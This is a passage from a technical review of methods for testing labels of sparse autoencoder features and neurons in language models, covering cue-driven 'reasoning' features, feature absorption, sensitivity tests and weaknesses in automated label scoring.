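The researchers tested how much carries over between datasets by sorting sentences into five groups by activation and checking whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. So some neurons are consistently associated with a word, but most of the associations found in one dataset are specific to that dataset.

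Sparse autoencoder features may be less prone to this illusion. The BERT neurons have some value on every sentence, so every dataset has ten top-activating sentences, even if none of them is relevant. A sparse feature can stay at zero throughout a dataset, in which case the researcher at least knows to try a different dataset.

### The search for "reasoning" features

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and several research groups have looked for features that represent this reasoning. They typically compare activations on reasoning text and ordinary text, then pick the features that differ most. But reasoning text is also full of phrases like "wait" and "let me", so this method can pick features that respond only to those phrases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether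 features chosen this way respond to reasoning or to the phrases.

They first reproduced the usual selection. They took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the activations. A d of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. The researchers repeated this for different models, layers and reasoning datasets, one of which held worked solutions to hard maths problems and the other answers to general questions.

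"Reasoning" was a loose label for the candidate features even before the researchers tested for surface cues. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the 14 main configurations. These are medium to large effects by the usual conventions, but too small for a feature to detect reasoning reliably. In one configuration, the researchers also ranked features by AUC, the chance that a random reasoning passage activates the feature more than a random ordinary one. Even the top 100 averaged only 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5.

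For each candidate, Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning passages and inserted a few of these cues into 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering two-word phrases through the text, and kept the result of whichever had the largest effect. The table combines their counts for the main configurations, which cover 1,400 candidates.

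| Effect of inserting tokens | Share of candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's headline figure is that 45% to 90% of candidates responded, including those with small effects. This range comes from the version published at ICML and applies only to the 14 main configurations of the 22 it covers. The first preprint, from January 2026, gave 59% to 94% across 20 configurations. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 43% to 56% of candidates responded, and no more than 8% had a large effect. The case for cues is therefore much stronger for some models than for others.

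Inserting tokens also didn't fully reproduce the response to reasoning text. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the candidate features' mean activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features dominate the mean, and for a typical candidate the inserted tokens account for about a third of the difference. The rest could come from the reasoning itself or from other words.

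Inserting tokens fills the cell of the crossed design that has the cue without the concept. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the features that responded to the inserted tokens also respond to reasoning without the cue. Some of those features could therefore be of the "either one" kind, active on the phrases and also on reasoning that lacks them.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

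The researchers tested both cells for a sample of 248 of the 364 candidates that had not responded to inserted tokens. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that most activated each feature, and it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text that fitted the hypothesis, and reworded the most strongly activating reasoning passages to avoid the hypothesized pattern.

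An ordinary text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning passages. A reworded passage counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

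The rewording improves on the January preprint, in which Gemini wrote new reasoning text for the false negatives. A feature might not activate on new text because the reasoning is a different type. If it stops activating when only the wording of a passage changes, the wording is the more likely reason.

Some of the published counterexamples are convincing. One feature of Gemma 3 4B was active on the phrase "First, I need to" in reasoning passages, but it was also strongly active on a story whose narrator has run from the subway and needs to catch their breath. Another feature was active on a passage about sharing 17 candies between two children, but not on a reworded version that reached the same answer by the same division.

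Other counterexamples are debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, someone works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Ma and colleagues include deliberative planning in their definition of reasoning, so the feature's activation on this text arguably fits the label. One of the rewordings drops the planning in the original and just states that context helps AI systems interpret ambiguous questions. Someone should have judged the texts without knowing the activations. Even so, clear counterexamples like the subway story are enough to show that a label as broad as "reasoning" is wrong for some of these features.

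The selected features also depended heavily on the dataset, as they had in BERT. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features from the maths solutions and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. If the features tracked reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped more.

### The steering check

Ma and colleagues also tested whether amplifying the candidates helps a model reason. They took the top three from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and added each feature's direction to the model's state, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. The table gives its scores with each feature amplified, and the change in percentage points.

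| Amplified feature | AIME | Change | GPQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | −6.7 | 13.6% | −24.3 |
| 0 | 10.0% | −16.7 | 20.2% | −17.7 |
| 578 | 26.7% | 0 | 33.3% | −4.6 |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 24 points. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and steering with two of the features lowered the model's score below that. Steering this strong probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. If so, the scores are weak evidence about what the features represent.

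Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reported a more encouraging result. Amplifying their reasoning features raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. They also found evidence that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities.

The Galichin group's results are also compatible with the cue explanation. According to Ma and colleagues, the group chose features that were active on a list of reasoning words. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could lengthen its reasoning and sometimes improve the answer without representing reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which large models did substantially better on AIME-style problems when researchers replaced the token that ends the model's thinking with "wait". Models that have learned to reason at length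 also write such words more often, which could explain why the features appear only in those models.

### Why a sparse autoencoder might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. In their simplified model of a reasoning passage, the cue always adds the same amount, a, to the internal state along one direction. The reasoning varies from passage to passage, so it adds a random mixture of k − 1 other directions, with an expected squared length of b². The typical value along each of these directions is only b/√(k − 1), which is small when k is large.

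With a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations, the best sparse code shrinks every value by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero. For example, if a = b = 1, the reasoning has 100 directions, and λ = 0.4, the cue's value falls from 1 to 0.8, so the code keeps 64% of its squared length. The reasoning values are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the code keeps only about 1% of their combined squared length, even though the cue and the reasoning contributed equally to the state. An autoencoder that keeps only the K largest values has the same bias, because the share of the reasoning it can keep shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows.

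The result assumes that reasoning is spread evenly over many directions at once. If a passage involved just one or two kinds of step, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking an answer, and each had its own direction, the values would be few and large and the code would keep them. The calculation also doesn't model how training produces the dictionary. It shows how features for cues could arise even when the dictionary contains the right directions, but it isn't evidence that this happened in the models tested.

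### Must a reasoning feature ignore wording?

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it activates reliably on reasoning in many domains, stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases like "therefore", and remains stable when someone rewords the reasoning. They describe this definition as intentionally strict.

A test that rejects a reasoning feature because it responds to phrases such as "therefore" may be too strict. A language model receives only text, and "therefore" is evidence that an argument is under way. If a phrase is 30 times as common in reasoning as elsewhere, the activation of a feature that tracks the probability of reasoning should rise when the phrase appears. Ma and colleagues accept that such phrases can be a genuine part of how people express reasoning. They object to treating a feature as a representation of reasoning when it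 may only track the phrases.

A hypothetical feature is active on 90% of reasoning with cue phrases, 70% of reasoning without them, 20% of ordinary text with them and 1% of ordinary text without them. Reasoning raises its activation rate by about 70 points, and the phrases raise it by about 20. "Reasoning" would be a reasonable label, with a note about the phrases. But if attempted counterexamples succeeded at the feature's ordinary error rates, ten rounds would almost certainly produce three false positives and three false negatives.

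The real features seem to have been worse than the invented one. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed no more than two, while the invented feature has only about a 20% chance of finishing that soon. The comparison is rough, because a language model that deliberately looks for a feature's weaknesses should succeed more often than ordinary error rates imply.

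Testing a feature on reworded texts can help show whether it tracks a concept or the wording that accompanies it. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) had a language model reword 500 pairs of texts for each of five personality traits while preserving their meaning. The selected features still met the original selection thresholds. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 of the reworded texts that expressed the trait and on 20 of their counterparts. For openness, the counts were 208 and 113, so the feature missed more than half of the texts with the trait and was active on nearly a quarter of the others. Although both features met the thresholds, the conscientiousness feature fits its label much better. Rewording may leave some cues in place. If the extraversion texts mention parties, a faithful paraphrase will probably mention them too.

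*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) locates a model's reasoning in its hidden states instead of in the steps it writes. On that view, the label "reasoning" could mean that a text sets out some reasoning or that the model is working something out. Ma and colleagues ran ready-made passages through the models, so their tests mainly address the first meaning. A feature that tracks the model's own reasoning might be inactive on an argument the model only has to read, and active on a plain sentence that takes some working out. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* also recommends deciding in advance which result would support one hypothesis and count against a rival. Here that would include deciding whether planning how to assemble a bookshelf counts as reasoning.

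Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features chosen by comparing activations. Their results don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. A crossed design could detect such features because both effects would be well above zero. The results also don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many features, which a researcher could look for by training a classifier on many features together and testing it on the four cells of the crossed design.

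Training the autoencoder on chunks of text instead of single tokens may also help. *Beyond Token Scale* tested autoencoders on backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another, with cues such as "wait" removed. An autoencoder trained on the average state of a chunk detected 66% of the cases, while two kinds trained on single tokens detected under 5%. These figures measure only sensitivity, so they need to be read together with the false-positive rate on sentences like "Please wait by the entrance", which contain the cue but no backtracking.

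## Revising a label, or concluding that the feature is at fault

When a label fails, as "reasoning" did for the features in the last section, the wording may be wrong, and a better label could pass. Or the feature may be so unreliable that no sensible label would fit. The pattern of errors gives a first idea of which explanation is right.

### What each kind of error suggests

| Result | First thing to try | Invented example |
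|---|---|---|
| Silent on some instances of the concept | Narrow the label, or suspect the feature | "mathematics" becomes "geometry" |
| Active on related texts outside the concept | Broaden the label | "chess" becomes "board games" |
| Active on two unrelated kinds of text | Split the label | "chess" becomes "chess, or Portuguese text" |
| No pattern in the active texts | Withdraw the label | "technical writing" becomes "no label found" |

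The first row is the hard one because either the label or the feature could be at fault. If a "mathematics" feature is active on 38 of 40 geometry texts and on almost no algebra or statistics, "geometry" is a better label and nothing is wrong with the feature. But if the feature is active on nearly all mathematics except texts that contain the word "quadratic", the label that predicts its activations well is "mathematics without quadratics". Nobody would have gone looking for that concept, so the gap is a reason to suspect the feature.

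Errors can also occur in both directions at once, as they did for the "days of the week" neuron. In that case, broadening or narrowing the label is not enough.

A split label is acceptable. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) allows a feature to respond to several unrelated topics, provided that the description covers all of them. But each half of the label needs its own test. If the feature in the table is active on 95% of chess texts and 20% of Portuguese ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives a sensitivity of 57.5%, which is not accurate for either topic.

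### New texts after every revision

Revising a label and retesting it on the same texts makes the label look better than it is. Suppose every label a researcher thinks of is correct on 60% of texts, and the test set has 20 texts. One label will get about 12 right. If the researcher tries ten labels and keeps the best, there is a 74% chance that it gets at least 15 right and a 41% chance that it gets at least 16. On 20 new texts, that label will get about 12 right.

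This calculation treats the ten labels' errors as independent, which overstates the problem for small rewordings. But people usually revise a label after looking at its errors, which can make the problem worse. A researcher who adds an exception for each of the eight errors will score 20 out of 20 on the same texts without learning anything about how the feature responds to other texts.

The remedy is to set texts aside in advance. A pool of 200 is enough for five rounds of 40, and the errors from each round guide the next revision. The old texts are still useful for rejecting a revision, since a label that fails on the texts that prompted it isn't worth testing on a new set.

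Researchers may also be tempted to keep adding texts until the result looks convincing. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses a test that allows this. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the feature has no real effect, the score's expected value is at most 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks it. Khera tests whether ablating a feature affects the model, but the same method could test a label. It would protect against stopping at a lucky moment but not against rewording the label, which creates a new hypothesis whose score has to start again from 1.

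Automated revision needs fresh texts even more, because it can try so many labels. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore multiple meanings. To expose labels that are too broad, they use a similarity measure to find close negative sentences, which serve as near misses. To capture multiple meanings, they write each label as a set of components instead of one phrase. Their explainer refines a label step by step through a tree of revisions. They report that the tree and the component format both improve label quality, and that the closer negatives reveal biases in existing methods.

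### Scoring a compound label clause by clause

Many labels make more than one claim, and one can be right while another is wrong. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such claims separately on a model that predicts protein structure. Databases record what many residues (the positions in a protein's chain of amino acids) do, so much of the checking can use those annotations instead of a language model's judgment.

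The researchers took 17 features whose examples shared a pattern clear enough for a language model to spot an odd one out. The model also wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. They divided each description by hand into a residue claim, such as "cysteine", and a context claim, such as "in zinc-coordinating motifs". They scored both by enrichment:

enrichment = (share of activating residues with the property) / (share of background residues with the property).

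The background was all residues for a residue claim, and only residues of the named type for a context claim. A context claim held if the whole 95% interval for its enrichment was above 1.

| Label | Residue enrichment | Context enrichment (95% interval) | Context claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the catalytic HRD motif | 39.7 | 114 (68–178) | holds |
| Cysteine in zinc-coordinating motifs | 53.1 | 8.9 (6.4–13.0) | holds |
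| Glycine in linker or loop regions | 14.6 | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | holds |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 18.2 | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | fails |
| Tyrosine at the edge of a disordered region | 35.4 | 1.29 (0.27–2.76) | fails |

All 17 residue claims held, but of the 16 context claims the researchers could test, only 11 held. A single score per label would have hidden the failed context claims because the residue claims were so strong.

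The glycine feature's enrichment in loops was 1.85 when measured against all residues, but 1.13 when measured against glycines alone. Most of the higher figure came from glycine itself, which is common in loops whether or not the feature is active. The label's clause about loops is therefore true but adds little.

The two failures in the table need different revisions. The proline feature is active on 86.5% of all prolines, so its label should be shortened to "proline", without the context clause. The tyrosine result is based on four activating residues in the claimed context, which is too few to refute the context clause, so that clause should stay on record as untested.

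The language model had been given some of the database's annotations when it wrote the descriptions, so Jedryszek and Crook repeated the scoring without the proteins it had been shown, and no verdict changed. When they removed every protein that had contributed any of a feature's example windows, shown to the model or not, two features had too few activations left to test and a third feature no longer passed.

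Enrichment tests whether a feature fires mainly on the pattern its label describes, but not whether it fires on every instance of that pattern. The histidine feature's label is a good description of where it fires, but the feature was strongly active on only nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, so the label is a poor guide to where the motif occurs.

The same method works for text. Suppose 70% of the texts that activate a "questions about cooking" feature are questions. If 70% of all cooking texts in the collection are also questions, that figure is no evidence that the feature responds to questions in particular, and the label should just be "cooking".

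### Splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder can divide a concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. In a larger dictionary, for example, separate features for algebra, geometry and so on may replace a single "maths" feature. Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Either feature would fail to fire on about half the tokens covered by the label "starts with L", but narrowing the label to lowercase or capital solves the problem.

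Absorption is a worse version of the same problem. The dictionary still has a general "maths" feature, but it doesn't activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. The algebra feature's direction includes the maths direction, so the autoencoder can still reconstruct the state.

The training penalty explains why this happens. Let m be the direction for maths and g the extra direction for algebra, both of length 1 and at right angles. Algebra is always maths, so the state on an algebra token is m + g. A dictionary without absorption would activate both features at 1, for a total activation of 2. An absorbing dictionary gives the algebra feature the direction (m + g)/√2 and activates it alone at √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the state exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. The encoder can keep the maths feature off on algebra tokens by giving it the row m − g,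 which returns 1 on other maths and 0 on algebra.

The saving depends on algebra never occurring without maths. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the more general of the two developed this gap, and the other two features were unaffected.

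They also found a clear case in a real model. Feature 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Only a small part of feature 1085's direction points towards "starts with S", but it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it contributes roughly as much of that information. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but ablation had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

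Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A researcher who finds unexplained misses should check which other features are active on the missed texts. If one specific feature is active on most of them, and its direction overlaps with the labeled feature's, absorption is a likely cause.

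I would keep the label "starts with S", publish its measured sensitivity, and list the features that activate in its place. This is more useful than changing the label to "starts with S, except 'short'", because the exception comes from how the autoencoder was trained and there may be dozens more. Another option is to treat this feature and those others as one detector that is active whenever any of them is. That detector needs its own test, because each added feature can bring false positives.

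Some researchers are trying to fix the dictionaries instead. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, train an autoencoder to learn general and specific features as a hierarchy. Earlier methods searched for such pairs after training, using the overlap between their activations. Absorption makes that unreliable because the general feature is inactive where the specific one is active.

### Testing a feature without its label

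When a feature doesn't activate on texts written to fit its label, either the label or the feature could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove this ambiguity by generating texts without using the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked for new texts of the same kind. They define a feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

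In a test on a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features with an automated label score of at least 0.9, which would have passed as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth.

The language model may have written bad texts, so human annotators compared 102 snippets with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each snippet came from. They rated 83% of the real activating texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature. Only one of these 62 generated texts seemed unrelated. At least one annotator was also an author, but the blinding makes that less of a concern.

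A few of the failures may still be artefacts. Eight of the highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no earlier context. A feature may also reliably track something people don't notice. In that case the feature isn't strictly unreliable, but a short label based on what people see in the examples will still fail.

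Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features were active, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they examined. These averages exclude features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and features that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the examples. The exclusions removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the results provide little evidence about features that are rare or need a long context.

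*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* follows this up for TopK autoencoders, using paraphrases instead of new texts. Larger dictionaries often have a larger k (the number of features kept) as well, so the study varied the two separately, using GPT-2. For rare features, here those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity depended almost entirely on k:

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
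| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

With a large k, many features have scores close to the cut-off, and a small change in wording can reorder them. One feature ranked 128th when k was 128, so it only just made the cut-off. After a paraphrase, it ranked 155th and dropped out. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it did so less than 1% of the time.

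This is hard to reconcile with a result from Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity tended to rise with the number of active features. The measurement may explain the difference, because the TopK study averaged each text's token states before encoding them, as the early draft of the GPT-2 exercise did, and this can change which features are active. Some rare features may also respond to particular words, in which case they should not activate when a paraphrase removes those words.

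Still, training can repair some gaps. The study added a penalty that pushes features active on the original text above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on held-out texts, but it barely helped in a Qwen model and had no useful effect in Gemma 2 9B.

A good label score doesn't show that the feature is sound, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns are fixed at random values or stay close to random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a standard label-based interpretability test, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

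### Separating the sources of failure

Several scores together can narrow down the cause of a failure. FADE, the framework from Puri and colleagues, has three that concern activations:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the label, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate them from random real texts.
- Responsiveness: a language model judges which real texts contain the concept, and the score measures how well activations separate those from the rest.
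- Purity: on the same real texts, the score measures how far the strong activations are confined to the concept.

The first two scores equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Purity is the average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. A fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the model's output.

One feature in their study responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Clarity is low because a language model given that label writes about belts in other senses. Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because few of the sampled real texts use the word in those senses. Another label describes its feature's main concept but has low purity because the feature also responds to other things, so the label needs a second part. A third label is far too broad and scores low on both responsiveness and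 purity. "Belt" is also too broad but scores high on both, so the same fault can produce different scores depending on which texts are in the sample.

FADE's clarity and the label-free test of Tian and colleagues work well together. Texts written from the label "belt" would not activate the feature, while texts written from its examples, such as "with three wins under her belt", should activate it, which would indicate that the label is at fault. If neither kind of text activated the feature, rewording the label would be unlikely to help.

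Another way to isolate the label's effect is to change the label while keeping the feature. Puri and colleagues did this for a dictionary of about 16,000 features, using a random sample of 1,000 features per dictionary. Their own labels had an average clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's, so part of the original shortfall was due to the labels. In a dictionary four times as large, the averages fell to 0.46 and 0.29. Puri and colleagues suspect that finer concepts are harder to put into words. Tian and colleagues' results, which did not involve labels, suggest that the features themselves also get worse.

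Kim and colleagues built DECODE to let people make this diagnosis for a whole dictionary. It assigns each feature to one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | none |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary | autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | explainer |
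| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | explainer |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | autoencoder |

The user first compares pairs of features with similar directions, then judges whether the labels of the remaining features fit, and finally looks for the source of any failure. The user starts with pairs because splitting can be impossible to see in a single feature. In one pair, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Both labels were faithful, and an expert noticed the problem only after reading the two features' examples side by side.

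Explainer failures call for a better prompt, while autoencoder failures call for retraining the autoencoder or discarding the feature. Three experts each used DECODE on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. They classified 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as having noisy activation. The two categories of explainer failure together made up only 5% to 9%.

Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Each expert gave a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgments assigned the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. The average F1 across categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own judgments but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Kim and colleagues still trust the finding that noise is the main problem, because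 all three experts reached it. But they acknowledge that features with several distinct meanings may not belong in the noise category, and those features may need only a split label.

The experts worked from 20 stored examples per feature, and one asked for a way to enter new text. Another first rejected the label "missing" for feature 10361 after finding few matching examples, but restored it after noticing that phrases like "citation omitted" also fit. It is worth asking a second person to read the examples and trying some new texts before withdrawing a label because the examples seem to have no pattern.

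## Label scores produced by language models

A dictionary can have 131,000 features, too many for people to write near misses for each one. To test labels at that scale, researchers use a second language model, called the scorer. The scorer receives a label and some text snippets and predicts where the feature is active. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations, so it depends on the scorer and the snippets as well as the label.

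### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, in which the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. An invented item for the label "years" might look like this:

| | Sales | rose | in | 2003 | by | 12 | percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

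The score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows, which is 0.94 here. In practice, the score is a single correlation across the tokens of all the snippets.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues argue that most of its detail is unnecessary. A sparse feature is zero almost everywhere, so a label should mainly predict whether the feature is active at all. They proposed two scores that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, in which the scorer answers only 1 for yes or 0 for no. In detection, the scorer is given whole snippets and decides which ones fit the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits.

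Their prompts include worked examples for the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". These four items are shortened versions:

| Score | Snippet | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 1 |
| Detection | names of months used in The Lord of the Rings | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Patriots «tight end» Rob Gronkowski | 1 |
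| Fuzzing | You should know this «about» offensive line coaches | 0 |

Even the examples in the detection prompt are inconsistent about the word "specifically", which appears in a label about football positions, specifically tight ends. The prompt marks a snippet about a tackle and a guard as fitting the label, but not one about a defensive end. The second answer is wrong if the label covers all positions, and the first is wrong if it covers only tight ends.

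For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 activating snippets (ten from each tenth of the activation range) and 100 inactive ones. They estimated that scoring 100,000 labels with Llama 3.1 70B, at 100 snippets per label, would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600, or $18,700 if the scorer has to generate its predictions one token at a time.

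The three scores can differ widely for the same label. One Gemma 2 9B feature is active on words like "is", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits it, but only 0.43 on detection, because it gives little indication of which sentences contain an active token. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because a scorer can easily match a marked web address to the label but can't predict which parts of the address will activate the feature.

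Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores. Researchers who report an "interpretability score" should therefore specify which scoring method they used.

### High scores and inaccurate labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons from a group of roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, about the top 0.6% of all labeled neurons. The labels of the audited neurons had an average F1 of only 0.56, with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a positive predictive value of 0.50. The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score within this group did not indicate a better label.

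The correlation is weak evidence about scores in general, because every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1. A label that scores 0.9 may still tend to be better than one that scores 0.3. But an F1 of 0.56 is low for labels that were supposed to be among the best. The study's intervention experiment, which concerned the neurons' effect on the model's output, had even more discouraging results.

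Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate label can get a high score. The simulation score used ten snippets, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest snippets all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error shows up only if a random snippet contains "2001". If a share p of all snippets do, the probability of getting at least one is

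1 − (1 − p)⁵.

With p = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the label would pass 99.5% of the time even though the neuron does not respond to half of what the label describes. A test with equal numbers of texts about each year would measure a sensitivity of 50%.

Detection and fuzzing use more snippets, but they have the same weakness when the inactive snippets are random. With 100 inactive snippets, the chance that at least one contains "2001" is still only 9.5%, and one wrong answer out of 200 would lower accuracy by half a percentage point. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive snippets can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular context. The hard negatives described earlier are one remedy.

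### A rule that only counts marks

Chen asked whether a program could get a good score without using the label. The study's main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. A typical run has 20 activating snippets and five inactive ones. The scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

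The rule works because the software marks tokens differently in the two kinds of snippet. In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum. In each inactive snippet, it marks n tokens at random, where n is the average number of active tokens per activating snippet, rounded up. This average includes active tokens below the 30% cut-off.

Suppose every activating snippet has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches the cut-off of 3, so each of these snippets has one mark. But n is 3, so each inactive snippet has three marks. Anyone who knows n can get every answer right by saying "no" to the snippets with three marks. In the real runs, inactive snippets had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

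The label-free rule had an advantage, because Chen gave it n, which the language models did not receive. Chen also tested two rules that don't need n:

| Rule | GPT-2: 500 original features | GPT-2: 500 held-out features | Gemma: 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| "No" if the snippet has n marks | 0.969 | | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the most-marked snippet in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
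| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

The last two rules did better than the scorers on GPT-2, including on the held-out features. On Gemma, which had only 27 runs, the span rule did worse than the scorers, and it is unclear from the data whether the rule above it did better.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with one version of the software. The exact version Neuronpedia used is unknown, but Chen's reproduced the stored order of the snippets in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstructed marks are right.

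The general limit on such rules is simple. Let P and N be the distributions of marks on the activating and inactive snippets. The best balanced accuracy available from the marks alone is

½ × (1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance between P and N, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If 90% of activating snippets have one mark, the other 10% have three, and all inactive snippets have three, then TV is 0.9 and the limit is 0.95. If the distributions match, the marks are no help and the limit is 0.5.

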